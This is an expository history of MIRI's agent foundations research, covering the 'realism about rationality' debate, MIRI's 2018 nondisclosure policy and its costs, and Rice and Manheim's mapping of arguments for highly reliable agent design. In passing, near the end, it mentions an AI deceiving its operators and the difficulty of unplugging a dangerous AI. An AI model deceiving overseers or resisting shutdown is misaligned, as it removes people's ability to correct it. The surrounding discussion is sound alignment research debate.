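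Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with precise equations and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of its more basic traits, because fitness depends on nearly everything about the organism and its environment. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks intelligence is more like momentum. Realists will find it natural to believe that there is a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, that there is an ideal decision theory, and that evidence supports one correct degree of belief even for a reasoner with limited computing power.

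Ngo had been thinking about these ideas for some time, but a conversation about ethics prompted him to write the essay. He had said that people could accept some contradictions in their moral preferences, and a friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and adopting it as an axiom. The friend thought a much more intelligent version of Ngo would find such contradictions intolerable. Ngo thought a much smarter agent might still be as messy as people are, and that there might be no single correct way to make him more intelligent.

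Ngo wrote mainly to explain his position and argued for it only briefly, on the grounds that intelligence looks messy in people, animals and neural networks. He said his scepticism about agent foundations was closely tied to his scepticism about this outlook.

Some readers recognised the outlook as their own. One, a former MIRI intern, expected there to be a theory of limited reasoners about as neat as electromagnetism. He said that if he learned no such theory existed, he would become more interested in experiments on deep learning and less interested in models of ideal agents such as AIXI. Another thought the outlook was mostly correct. On this view, an abstract theory of intelligence would help AI engineers roughly as complexity theory helps algorithm designers, by showing what kinds of guarantee they can hope for.

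Demski rejected the description. He did not think there was a true rationality or a true decision theory. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about what people mean by words such as "agency", and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while researchers remained so confused. In a later review, he called Ngo's essay a straw man of the view it criticized. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that this hardly affected the case for studying it, since biologists were right to want a theory of evolution even though fitness may be hard to calculate.

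Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, then tried to identify the disagreement. He argued that people can build complicated things on top of a theory only if the theory is very precise. A programmer who writes "x + y" can rely on the machine to add without thinking about how it does so, which lets other programmers build many more layers on top. Imprecise theories can still support conclusions about things close to them. For example, biologists can infer from natural selection that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Shah expected theories of rationality to be imprecise and thought that real AI systems were at least two layers removed from them, so he doubted that MIRI's work would help anyone align such systems.

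Demski agreed that this was a real point of disagreement, but he had a different idea of how a theory could make people confident in a system. He pointed to computer security, where a good argument that a system is safe relies on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than on an exact model of the attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions would still have to be about the system that people actually build, and that an imprecise theory of rationality would make it hard to state them or to be sure of them.

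Ngo revised his claim in response to Demski, saying that some concepts stop making sense when taken to an extreme. One organism can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" may not mean anything, and perhaps "perfect rationality" doesn't either. He thought MIRI was mostly studying the extreme case. Demski partly agreed, and said that agent foundations might have put too much emphasis on that case. But he pointed out that the main purpose of logical induction was to deal with limited computing power. He said MIRI had inherited the perfectly rational agent from Bayesian decision theory, and agent foundations research was an attempt to take that model apart and make it fit the physical world better.

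Ngo correctly saw that the argument needs a premise at this point, but the premise he described is stronger than the argument requires. The research can help with alignment only if a theory of agents tells people something useful about the systems that developers build. The theory doesn't have to be as simple as Newton's laws, and there doesn't have to be an ideal form of rationality. Shah's version is closer to the real disagreement and to what Dewey had said in 2017. Rice also thought Ngo's original objection was off the mark, because it amounted to saying that there was no such mathematical theory to discover.

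Ngo had some grounds for his interpretation, though. At least one person close to the field held the belief Ngo described and said that his own research interests depended on it. MIRI's writing also suggested this interpretation. A few weeks after Ngo's essay, Yudkowsky explained the research with an analogy to Newtonian mechanics, the source of Ngo's concept of momentum, and Soares's update relied on Maxwell's equations. Soares added that most people at MIRI did not expect alignment to compress nearly as well as those equations, but a reader could easily miss this.

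In the exchange, Demski also gave a reason that the three MIRI texts barely mention. He told Shah that he, too, was pessimistic about developing the theory in time to affect real AI systems. But he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without it, so he worked on the assumption that the theory could be developed in time. He also thought he was better suited to this than to other work. Someone with his view could give the theory a small chance of success and still think it the best thing to work on. Evidence that another approach to alignment was promising would therefore be more likely to change his mind than an argument that intelligence is messy.

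Ngo later changed his position. He wrote that he now basically endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, and that researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. When a reader asked whether he had written up his reasons, he linked to the closest thing he had.

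## 2018 to 2021: nondisclosure by default and its effects

Nate Soares announced in November 2018, in the same update that explained deconfusion, that MIRI would stop publishing most of its research. Under a policy he called "nondisclosed-by-default", results would stay "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit for safety.

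The policy also meant that MIRI would no longer make it a priority to explain its research to outsiders. Soares admitted in a footnote that he and other senior staff had "never been particularly good at explaining what we're doing and why", so the inconvenience to outsiders might not be new, but until then MIRI had at least been trying. For a newcomer this matters as much as the missing results, because it affects how well the reasons for all of MIRI's research are explained, including the research it still published.

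### MIRI's reasons

Soares wanted only to explain how he saw the decision, not to give an argument that would persuade every rational person in his position.

Soares's most general reason was urgency. Many people at MIRI were alarmed by how fast machine learning was progressing, and writing for outsiders took researchers' time away from research. He also thought that most work motivated by concern about advanced AI already aimed to influence or build the field, so MIRI could add more by working on alignment directly. He expected good ideas about alignment to spread quickly once they were coherent.

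Soares didn't think outsiders would lose much in the meantime. Machine learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction. He kept meeting "deep misunderstandings" among readers of MIRI's papers, and concluded that "they weren't drawing a lot of benefit from my current ramblings anyway". These misunderstandings could also have been a reason to explain the work better, and after Open Philanthropy's 2016 review he had blamed his own explanations for a similar failure. His conclusion in 2018 makes sense only if better explanations would have taken too much effort or would have had to wait until MIRI understood the subject better, and he believed both.

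Soares also worried that MIRI's ideas might help people to build more capable AI without making it safer. He illustrated the uncertainty with two kinds of mathematics. An ordinary program might store the square root of 2 as 1.414 and keep no record of the error. Interval arithmetic instead stores a lower and an upper bound, say 1.414 and 1.415. Squaring these gives about 1.9994 and 2.0022, and the right answer must lie between them. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so its inventor would have no reason to hide it. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, although nobody can pick out photographs of cats with it alone. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment could plausibly resemble either one, but that it was very hard to predict which.

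Soares pointed out that this worry matters less if advanced AI is close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it. Speed matters more in that case. MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, so they could reasonably weigh both considerations, but an outsider with a firm view on when advanced AI will arrive should discount one of them.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes a small MIRI team of 2022 and 2023 whose researchers considered the same danger in more concrete terms. If sharing a project's ideas carries a 15 per cent chance of greatly advancing AI capabilities, whether or not the project succeeds, then a project with a 10 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if success is worth more than one and a half times the harm from that advance. If the chance of success is 1 per cent, success has to be worth more than fifteen times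 the harm. People find it hard to tell a 10 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance in such cases, yet the decision to share can depend on which is right.

Another reason for the policy was to keep worries about misuse from inhibiting researchers' thinking. Soares reported that he and others at MIRI flinched away from ideas when they had not yet thought through how someone might misuse them. At retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private, researchers reported thinking more freely and getting further in their brainstorming. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues straight away and consider its dangers later, before releasing it more widely. The evidence for this benefit is researchers' impressions of their own thinking. The private retreats also helped them focus by freeing them from wondering how their work would look to other people, which Soares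 counted as a separate and smaller benefit. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from losing the fear of doing harm.

Two of these reasons seem to conflict, since research that is useless to outsiders can hardly be dangerous in their hands. Soares answered that an idea with no use today may still lead to a powerful one five or ten years later. This is coherent, but it does not indicate when an idea would become safe to release.

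### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five costs, and said that MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of them:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, since it would have fewer chances to try working with them. It planned to work hard to offset part of this.
- Researchers elsewhere would no longer benefit from MIRI's insights as they emerged. Soares was not very worried about this.
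- Visitors and outside researchers would give MIRI less useful feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping research private would itself take effort and have social costs.

MIRI thought it would probably bear the last three in full. Soares also acknowledged a "real cost" to the few outside researchers who cared about the same problems, and invited them to get in touch or join.

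When Bensinger (2018) linked to the update on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a commenter named Donald Hobson pointed out that the list leaves out people who are still learning. He thought many of the people who would make the important breakthroughs were not yet researchers. In his view, a bright student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, and would then arrive having thought along the right lines for years. Hobson suggested that MIRI put rough notes online once it was confident they were safe, because dedicated readers would work through them.

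Other comments show early drawbacks of the policy. One reader, who was planning a doctoral dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, thought the policy might be beneficial but said he would find it frustrating to spend years duplicating insights that MIRI already had. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, tried to work out MIRI's alternative to current machine learning from a one-line description. He doubted that any method could produce a simple system for recognising cats, and guessed that MIRI might want to build systems from small reusable parts, each about as complicated as a single human thought. Nobody in the thread told him whether his guess was close.

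A third, John Maxwell, thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimisation" in two senses. In mathematics, to optimise is to find the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value. MIRI also used the word for what an agent does when it changes its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell argued that the two have little in common and that the known methods for them are often very different. His criticism was relevant to the private research, which had new foundations for optimisation as a main theme, but he could respond only to the wording of a strategy update.

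### What MIRI withheld and what it published

MIRI described its new research directions in outline, saying they came from ideas that Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares had developed separately. It was building software to test its intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. It hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through many small adjustments. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made very transparent, and to run experiments on some deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer. Soares did not expect to share the technical details soon. Years later, a person who could list most of MIRI's public results from memory wrote that they knew little about its private agenda except that it had existed and involved Haskell programmers.

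Outsiders could follow the project only through MIRI's annual accounts of how it felt the work was going. In its review of 2018, MIRI described progress as "steady and significant", though slower than it would have liked. A year later it still felt that it was making steady progress, but was disappointed by the concrete results. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the work and looking for new approaches. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

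Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. The answer matters to the reasons for agent foundations research. Bad management of a software project would not cast doubt on the older work, but a flaw in the theory might also be present in some of that work, because Soares had described the new directions as an attack on the same kind of problem from new angles. Nobody outside MIRI had the technical details needed to form a view.

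MIRI explained in 2020 that it had been running many other research programmes alongside the new directions, and that most of this work was private too. It was therefore not simply hiding its software and publishing its mathematics. MIRI warned that its public work was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole".

Even so, a good deal of agent foundations research came out. Demski and Garrabrant expanded "Embedded Agency" in 2020, clarifying some discussions and adding several subsections. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth. Demski wrote a series of posts that he considered signs of an important "shift in perspective" in the field, away from some standard assumptions about probabilities and utility functions, though he had not yet brought the ideas together.

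In these years Garrabrant mainly studied what an agent is, before asking how it should reason. In the usual model, an agent and its environment stay separate over time and exchange signals through a fixed channel. In his theory of Cartesian frames, the separation depends on how someone chooses to divide up a situation. A frame is a table whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the ways the environment might be. Each cell is the world that results. Suppose the rows are "take an umbrella" and "leave it", and the columns are "rain" and "sun". If the agent can see the weather before deciding, the table has more rows, such as "take it only if it rains". The table's rows therefore capture what the agent can observe, so the theory needs no separate channel for observations.

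Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) deals with the order of events. Its method splits a set of possibilities into independent features, somewhat as one factors a number. Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes, and one can identify the outcome either from the results of both coins or from the result of the first coin and whether the coins match. If each coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the coins match 60 per cent of the time when the first shows heads but only 40 per cent when it shows tails. Matching is therefore not independent of the first coin, or likewise of the second, which leaves the two coins as the basic features. Whether they match depends on both, so in Garrabrant's sense it comes after each of them. This account of time is relevant to decision theory because an agent that can prove things about its own future action no longer simply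 learns first and then decides.

These papers continue work on the questions in "Embedded Agency" and have no evident connection with Haskell programs. A reader could study them closely without learning what most of MIRI's staff were doing.

### The missing tiling paper

One withheld result is easy to trace, because MIRI mentioned it several times. The tiling problem is about how an agent can approve successors much like itself. By 2014 Fallenstein and Soares had shown that certain proof-based agents could tile in environments about which they could prove some basic helpful properties. MIRI's *New report* (2014) introduced a follow-up in which Soares proved that causal graphs with a specific structure are one such environment. (A causal graph is a diagram of which things influence which.)

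In the 2018 update, Soares wrote that while working mainly on the new directions he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem". He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", explaining that he was not spending much time on papers. In a fundraising appeal at about the same time, MIRI (2018) called its recent public work on agent foundations "relatively small" compared with Soares's paper and another forthcoming one, on systems that develop goals of their own. The following year, in its review of 2018, MIRI still described the tiling paper as forthcoming and asked readers not to confuse Soares's result with one by Sam Eisenstat, who had solved a version of the problem for agents with logical uncertainty.

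Neither MIRI's long report on 2020 nor its list of publications as of June 2026 includes the paper Soares promised. In May 2025 James Payor, whom MIRI had hired in 2018, posted *Working through a small tiling result* on LessWrong. He thought his result was relevant to a general answer to the tiling problem, and asked readers for references to the literature. As a former colleague of Soares's, Payor would probably have known about a published solution. Soares may have shared his result in some less visible form, but the paper had apparently not appeared more than seven years after he announced it.

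The reason may have been lack of time rather than danger. MIRI published the other forthcoming paper in 2019, as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Its five authors included an intern and three outside collaborators, who had an interest in finishing it, whereas Soares had already said that writing papers was a low priority for him.

Whatever the reason, outsiders lost both a theorem and evidence they could have used to judge MIRI's research. Soares had offered the result as an example of how MIRI's separate lines of research were starting to connect, which was part of his case for the new directions. He also hoped outsiders would come to judge MIRI researchers' intuitions by their track record, and a solution to one of MIRI's oldest problems would have added to it. Outsiders don't know whether Soares overcame the Löbian obstacle or found assumptions under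 which it never arises.

### Secrecy inside MIRI

MIRI had become secretive before it announced the policy. Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the logical induction paper, worked there from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalled that many researchers had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, runs workshops on reasoning and worked closely with MIRI.) By her account, MIRI told researchers not to ask each other about their work, in case a colleague had to reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

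She also reported that people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion could bring it sooner. This kind of secrecy covers more than technical results. One reason for starting on the theory now is a view about how much time is left, so a newcomer needs to hear that view debated.

MIRI's staff remembered things differently. Soares wrote in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, a discussion under a later post by Taylor, that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". One of MIRI's leaders recalled researchers discussing at length what each project could keep private. Project leads could withhold their results and the direction of their research, but people disagreed about whether they could also hide who was working with them. This leader remembered telling researchers to come to them with any difficulties,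 mainly to get everyone back to the research. Taylor replied that she specifically remembered the rule being announced from the top down at a meeting and arguing against it, though she accepted that not everyone remembered this.

The accounts agree that some researchers could not count on knowing what their colleagues were doing. Newcomers to a field normally learn the unwritten reasons for its research from everyday talk with colleagues, so this secrecy could slow the spread of tacit knowledge even within one building. But Taylor left before MIRI announced the 2018 policy, which Soares hoped would let staff share half-formed ideas more freely among themselves. Her account is therefore good evidence that secrecy began by 2017, but much weaker evidence about how staff worked under the 2018 policy.

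### Papers, money and recruits

The most obvious place to look for an effect is MIRI's own list of publications, which files papers by year:

| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 17 |
| 2015 | 14 |
| 2016 | 12 |
| 2017 | 7 |
| 2018 | 2 |
| 2019 | 3 |
| 2020 and 2021 together | 3 |
| 2022 and 2023 together | 0 |

MIRI averaged about fourteen papers a year from 2014 to 2016 and two a year from 2018 to 2021. The nondisclosure policy can't explain the whole fall, because the number had already dropped by more than half between 2014 and 2017, and MIRI announced the policy only in the last weeks of 2018. Earlier secrecy and Soares's dislike of academic papers may each account for some of the decline. The count is also a rough measure, since the early years include papers on topics such as embryo selection and the history of nuclear weapons.

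The list also leaves out most forum posts, where much of the research had moved. In its review of 2018, MIRI named about thirty technical posts and papers from that year. Garrabrant had predicted how much progress MIRI would publish in each area of agent foundations, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest. He had predicted a 3 for both decision theory and world-models, but rated the published work 2 in decision theory and 1 in world-models. He had predicted a 2 for robust delegation and rated it 1. He rated subsystem alignment and a miscellaneous category 2, as he had predicted.

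MIRI warned that these scores were not a good guide to its overall progress, because more of its research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected when he made his forecasts. It then stopped making such forecasts because it could not predict what it would disclose. Outsiders therefore lost one of the few regular checks on whether MIRI's researchers could tell in advance which problems they could make progress on.

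Taylor wrote in 2021 that MIRI had produced many fewer good publications since 2017, and she did not believe that its private research was as good as its earlier public research. She acknowledged that disillusionment might have affected her view. Another commenter agreed that MIRI had lost something important around 2017.

There is little sign of the expected difficulty with donors in MIRI's funding figures. By December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year. Open Philanthropy alone had given $4.38 million, more than its entire three-year grant from 2017. One critic did object that people should not fund researchers merely because they say they are doing good work, since their silence might also mean that they had nothing worth publishing or that they enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets.

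Recruitment also went reasonably well at first. MIRI wanted to hire ten researchers in 2018 and 2019. It hired three in 2018, and later expected to reach six to eight by the end of 2019. The software projects helped because good programmers were easier to find than mathematicians with MIRI's taste. MIRI hired much more slowly for agent foundations, and still mostly from people it already knew. Applications to its summer fellows programme rose from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, but this was before the policy became public.

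MIRI relied heavily on meeting people to offset the loss of published work. It ran eight AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops with CFAR in 2018 and paid the participants' expenses. At each one, programmers spent four and a half days discussing AI risk, techniques for clearer thinking, and the research of MIRI and other groups. One participant joined MIRI full-time that year, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others went to work for other safety organisations.

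Soares explained why personal contact might work better than reading. He wrote that many people thought MIRI's outlook weird or wrong when they first met it, and that some of them came to find it sensible after months or years of exposure. To anyone who wanted to try this, he recommended several books, the workshops, and "just hanging out with folks in or near MIRI". He added that people should change their minds because MIRI was right, and "not because we all got tricked by false-but-compelling ideas". Someone persuaded through long exposure may find it hard to tell which has happened, and the nondisclosure policy left outsiders with less to check MIRI's outlook against.

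The workshops could reach only a few people and were not mainly for beginners. A recruiter admitted only applicants he judged to be "probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar". MIRI decided against hiring one participant after a workshop, and the recruiter later explained that the participant had too little background in AI safety. People who had not yet learned the reasons for the research could therefore lose access to those who might have taught them.

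The pandemic makes the policy's effects after early 2020 hard to measure. In March 2020, MIRI moved most of its operations from Berkeley to more rural areas. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here’s what happened next*, a software engineer reports that MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic no longer prevented hiring, and never did. The recruiter had left MIRI in 2020, according to his LinkedIn page (cited by an applicant in *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*), but his automated replies were still sending candidates to the same entrance test. At the end of the year, other staff left because MIRI was giving up the projects that suited them. Any of these changes could have caused a shortage of newcomers after 2020.

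### How much the policy added

Some people defended the policy when it appeared. Ben Pace thought that keeping research closed by default was "a very bad strategy" for building a field, but that it made sense for an organisation that intended to do only research for a few years. He was impressed by the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck's account of learning to follow his own questions by working alone for three years. David Manheim saw a parallel in biosecurity, where experts avoid discussing some defences in public because describing them could give an attacker ideas. In a later discussion, another defender argued that an organisation has to set up its rules on secrecy early, because it may be too late by the time it knows it has a dangerous secret.

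Critics were more concerned that others could learn too little from MIRI. One called it a "central point of failure" for learning, because in some areas nobody outside knew what it had tried, what had failed or why. Other researchers would repeat its mistakes or have to take its word that an approach was hopeless. This criticism became stronger once the new directions had failed. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other proposals for alignment, and part of their authority came from years of work that outsiders could not examine.

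The nondisclosure policy probably made the motivation for the older problems only slightly harder to learn. Open Philanthropy's advisors had the papers in 2016, but some of the advisors still could not say why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty. Publishing more results of the same kind would not have fixed that. The best introductions to the subject came out within weeks of the policy, and MIRI kept improving one of them.

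The policy did much more to hide MIRI's research taste. A newcomer can learn which problems experienced researchers consider promising by watching what they choose to work on, which attempts they drop and what they do next. From 2018, outsiders could see only a selection of MIRI's work, which MIRI itself called unrepresentative. Someone who read everything MIRI published in 2019 would have had little chance of predicting how its senior researchers would spend 2020.

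Several of Soares's reasons for silence were temporary. He thought early ideas were too confused to be worth explaining, and expected MIRI to share them once it understood them better. MIRI gave up on the new directions before that happened. It then no longer had to protect the project's momentum, though it might still have feared that the ideas could help someone build more capable AI, and some of its staff hoped to rescue them. Other researchers could have learned from a technical account of the failure which of the project's assumptions had held up. MIRI did not publish its next strategy update until 2024, when it repeated Soares's verdict that the research had largely failed.

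## 2019 to 2022: outsiders rebuild the case from the written record

By 2020, much had been written about why MIRI had studied logical uncertainty, but it was scattered across papers, strategy updates and comments on other people's essays. Issa Rice gathered much of this material that June in a forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, which he and David Manheim later turned into a paper. The two texts are probably the most systematic attempt by outsiders to state the motivation for the research from existing sources.

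Rice started from the debates that followed Daniel Dewey's 2017 assessment and Richard Ngo's 2018 essay on "realism about rationality". He called his wiki page on the subject *Something like realism about rationality*, explaining that he wrote "something like" because people disagreed even about what they were disagreeing about. He therefore described three possible "worlds", each with a different argument for the research. In each world, that argument is the one that most motivates people at MIRI, and critics reject the research because they reject the argument. Rice collected quotations as evidence for each world, then looked for the claim that would divide the two sides.

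In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) said a paper was needed because people had debated the research in several places, some of them private, and no single resource listed the arguments. They reviewed published and informal writing and consulted experts who had taken a position. In his announcement, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice called the paper a revised and expanded version of his earlier post. The paper lays out each argument and the objections to it, but does not try to settle the debate.

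### Four arguments

Rice and Manheim used MIRI's own term for the research, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), and found four arguments for it.

- *Incidental utility:* HRAD research improves people's understanding of some topics that matter for AI safety, so it has some value. Wei Dai, for example, had argued that decision theory helps people understand how AI systems might fail because of flawed decision procedures.
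- *Deconfusion:* People who are less confused about agents will be better at predicting, detecting and fixing safety problems, and at judging whether a system is doing what they want. The research doesn't have to end in a precise theory.
- *Precise specification:* Researchers can find a theory of rational agency exact enough for people to build an agent from the ground up and understand how it reasons.
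- *Prediction:* Researchers can find a theory that takes any agent at all, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands, and tells people roughly how it will behave.

Rice had set aside the incidental utility argument in 2020. It is the easiest to defend, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to fund HRAD or something else. The other three are all arguments that HRAD is the most important kind of safety research and that people cannot align advanced AI without it.

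Some of the paper's own evidence supports only a weaker claim. Abram Demski came close to the paper's claim when he called safety work "fairly hopeless" as long as researchers remained so confused. But the paper attributes to Nate Soares only the view that a better understanding of AI makes it likelier that people can deal with deception and other failures. MIRI had softened the same point in its research agenda, changing "necessary" to "important". A critic who refuted the paper's claim might therefore fail to persuade some of MIRI's researchers.

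The paper's definition of "precise" comes from Rohin Shah's argument that people can build many layers on a theory only if it is exact. A precise theory still works two or more levels away from its subject, while an imprecise one works at most one level away. Rice distinguished levels of abstraction, which are layers like those in computer programming, from levels of indirection, which are steps between a piece of research and the result someone wants from it. HRAD is two steps away because it has to improve people's understanding of machine learning, which then has to help them with advanced AI.

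Manheim had objected to this definition in a comment on Rice's post. He argued that every extra level loses some accuracy, even with an excellent theory, and that what matters is whether people can measure the loss. Economists know that people are not perfectly rational, but they can roughly estimate the error this assumption causes. Behavioural economics describes people better, but its errors are harder to quantify, so it is less useful for predicting how a whole market will settle. The paper Manheim later co-wrote still kept the original definition. His version seems better, because it depends on how wrong a theory will be about a real system, which people need to know when deciding whether to trust that system.

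### Understanding one system or all of them

Rice and Manheim used a distinction from logic to separate precise specification from prediction. Let P(x) mean "we can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the advanced AI system x will act". Precise specification requires a theory for which

∃x P(x): there exists at least one such system that we understand.

Prediction requires a theory for which

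∀x P(x): we understand every such system.

An engineer may know how to design one bridge that will certainly stand without being able to tell whether any given structure will. Similarly, researchers with a more modest theory could choose a design to suit it, while researchers who rely on prediction must deal with whatever system developers build. Prediction is the harder goal, and showing that it is impossible would not show that precise specification is impossible too.

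Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, thought prediction was too ambitious. In the comments on Rice's post, she cited the mathematician H. G. Rice's theorem that no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. For example, no method can always tell whether a program will ever do something harmful. Given any harmless program p, a programmer could write a new program that runs p and then, if p finishes, does something harmful. A method that could always detect harm would therefore reveal whether p ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. Kosoy concluded that researchers would need to put at least some restrictions on an agent's design.

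John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote in the same comments that prediction was his main goal and that he expected it to be achievable. Rice and Manheim's paper quotes a later clarification in which he compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles. In principle, physicists could calculate the behaviour of a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice they can predict little of interest without statistical mechanics. Such a theory could be useful without answering every question about every possible program, so the theorem does not rule it out. But the comparison weakens "for all", because statistical mechanics gives good predictions only for systems that meet certain conditions.

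A different weakness of precise specification is that somebody must use the design. If developers first reach advanced AI by training neural networks, a theory of one well-understood agent will describe a system that nobody has built. Open Philanthropy's advisors had reached a similar conclusion about deep learning in 2016.

### The case as a formula

Rice and Manheim summed up the case for making HRAD a priority as a Boolean expression, a statement built from simpler ones with "and" and "or":

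S and M and (I or (F and U) or P)

- S: AI safety matters.
- M: The machine learning safety agenda is not promising.
- I: Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps people to align advanced AI.
- F: People can find a precise theory of rationality.
- U: People can use that theory to help align advanced AI.
- P: People can find a theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent.

Rice's 2020 version left out S and kept the other five statements. He used it to show why the debate was so hard to finish. Two people could agree that M and F are true and that I and U are false, and still not know whether the research is worth prioritising, because that would depend entirely on P. If MIRI's researchers said they did not rely on P, the two people could end their debate there. Rice therefore asked supporters and critics to say which world they thought they were in, or to confirm that several of the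 arguments applied.

The formula includes the condition that people can use a precise theory for alignment, but omits the same condition for a predictive theory. Rice and Manheim acknowledge in the text that a critic could accept that a predictive theory exists and still deny that it would help. For example, knowing that a system will deceive its operators does not tell them how to build one that won't. The last part of the formula should therefore read "P and people can use it".

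The formula also depends heavily on M, so good prospects for machine learning safety would defeat the whole case. But Rice and Manheim report wide agreement that it is worth pursuing several approaches at once, and someone who thinks so can support HRAD without believing that the alternatives will fail. The formula is about whether HRAD should come first, a narrower question than whether anyone should do it.

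The formula also leaves out the individual research problems, as Dewey's four-step version of the case did in 2017. A reader could judge every part of it and still not know why, for example, someone would study the digits of pi to become less confused about agents.

### Arguments nobody had claimed

When Rice and Manheim sorted the quotations, they found that supporters had sometimes used more than one argument, or had not made clear which one they were using. Demski, for instance, had used the deconfusion argument when he gave his own confusion as his reason for working on agent foundations. But he had also written that he expected people to eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, which fits the precise specification argument. The two statements are consistent, but doubting that a precise theory exists is an objection only to the second.

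Eliezer Yudkowsky's statements also supported more than one interpretation. He had told Open Philanthropy that the ideas useful for a safe AI would have very simple cores. Ten years earlier, he had written that creating human-level AI would require enough mastery of rationality to build a rationalist "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". Rice and Manheim cited this earlier remark as a hint of precise specification, though they noted that he was writing about AI in general, not specifically about safety.

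Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction argument, but some critics seemed to think that MIRI relied on it. Their main example was Dewey, and part of his post fits this reading because he doubted that a theory of ideal reasoning would reveal how a neural network could fail. But elsewhere in the paper, Rice and Manheim say that his criticisms could also apply to precise specification, and in 2020 Rice had found it hard to tell which argument Dewey had in mind. The evidence that critics misread MIRI is therefore weaker than the evidence that MIRI was unclear.

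Ngo admitted under Rice's post that he had made mistakes of this kind. On a couple of occasions, he wrote, his criticisms had turned out not to concern anything that mattered to the researchers. He explained that when nobody has laid out a position clearly, a critic must clarify it before rebutting it. By 2020 he was enthusiastic about deconfusion in general, but he wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

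The objections in the paper look different once they are matched to the arguments:

- Shah doubted that MIRI would ever have a theory precise enough to work two levels away, and thought an imprecise one would not help people align real systems. This covers both deconfusion and precise specification.
- Paul Christiano seemed to doubt that a precise theory exists. Rice and Manheim relied on Jessica Taylor's summary of his views, which includes the intuition that the details of good reasoning may be "messy".
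- Dewey doubted that a precise theory would be useful even if researchers found one, partly because the descriptions that HRAD might produce could be too demanding for practical AI.

In 2016, Christiano had been the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisors about MIRI's research. If Taylor's summary is accurate, he could doubt that good reasoning has a neat theory and still see value in trying to understand it. This position is easy to miss when people are described as simply for or against HRAD.

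In the comments on Rice's post, Shah also exempted one of MIRI's examples of deconfusion from his objection, the realisation that people can't count on being able to unplug a dangerous AI. He thought this was valuable, and because it was already about AI safety, it was only one level away from real systems. He was sceptical of the mathematical work because it was further away. In a separate comment, Kosoy listed goals that she thought theory could reach. Ideally, researchers would have a practical algorithm and a proof that it was aligned. Failing that, they might prove that an impractical algorithm was aligned and argue that a practical one resembled it closely enough. At the least, they could produce rigorous models of every way a system might fail. Shah replied that he was more optimistic about these plans, because each was directly about the system that people would eventually build.

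### How much came from the text alone

Rice's 2020 post already contained three of the paper's four arguments and nearly all of the formula. Ben Cottier, Joe Bernstein and Shah, who was a critic of HRAD, had given him feedback before he posted it. So Rice, a patient outsider, reconstructed most of the case from written sources without MIRI's help.

Some of those sources existed only because outsiders had already asked questions. The distinction between building an agent and predicting one came from a brief remark in a comment Demski wrote during the debate over Ngo's essay, and Rice wasn't sure he had understood it. Two years later, after consulting experts, Rice and Manheim still warned that their version might differ from what Demski had intended, so the paper's central distinction may be partly their own invention.

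Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, commented on the post and on a draft of the paper. He thought that deconfusion and precise specification were approximately right, but that nobody could achieve prediction while advanced AI was still a new technology. His own version of the case was that mathematics can help people understand reasoning, and that along the way they will probably improve their informal descriptions of it and discover that some of their basic concepts were wrong. He had not checked this version with any MIRI researchers, and he warned that they disagreed with one another about the most likely way to achieve aligned AI.

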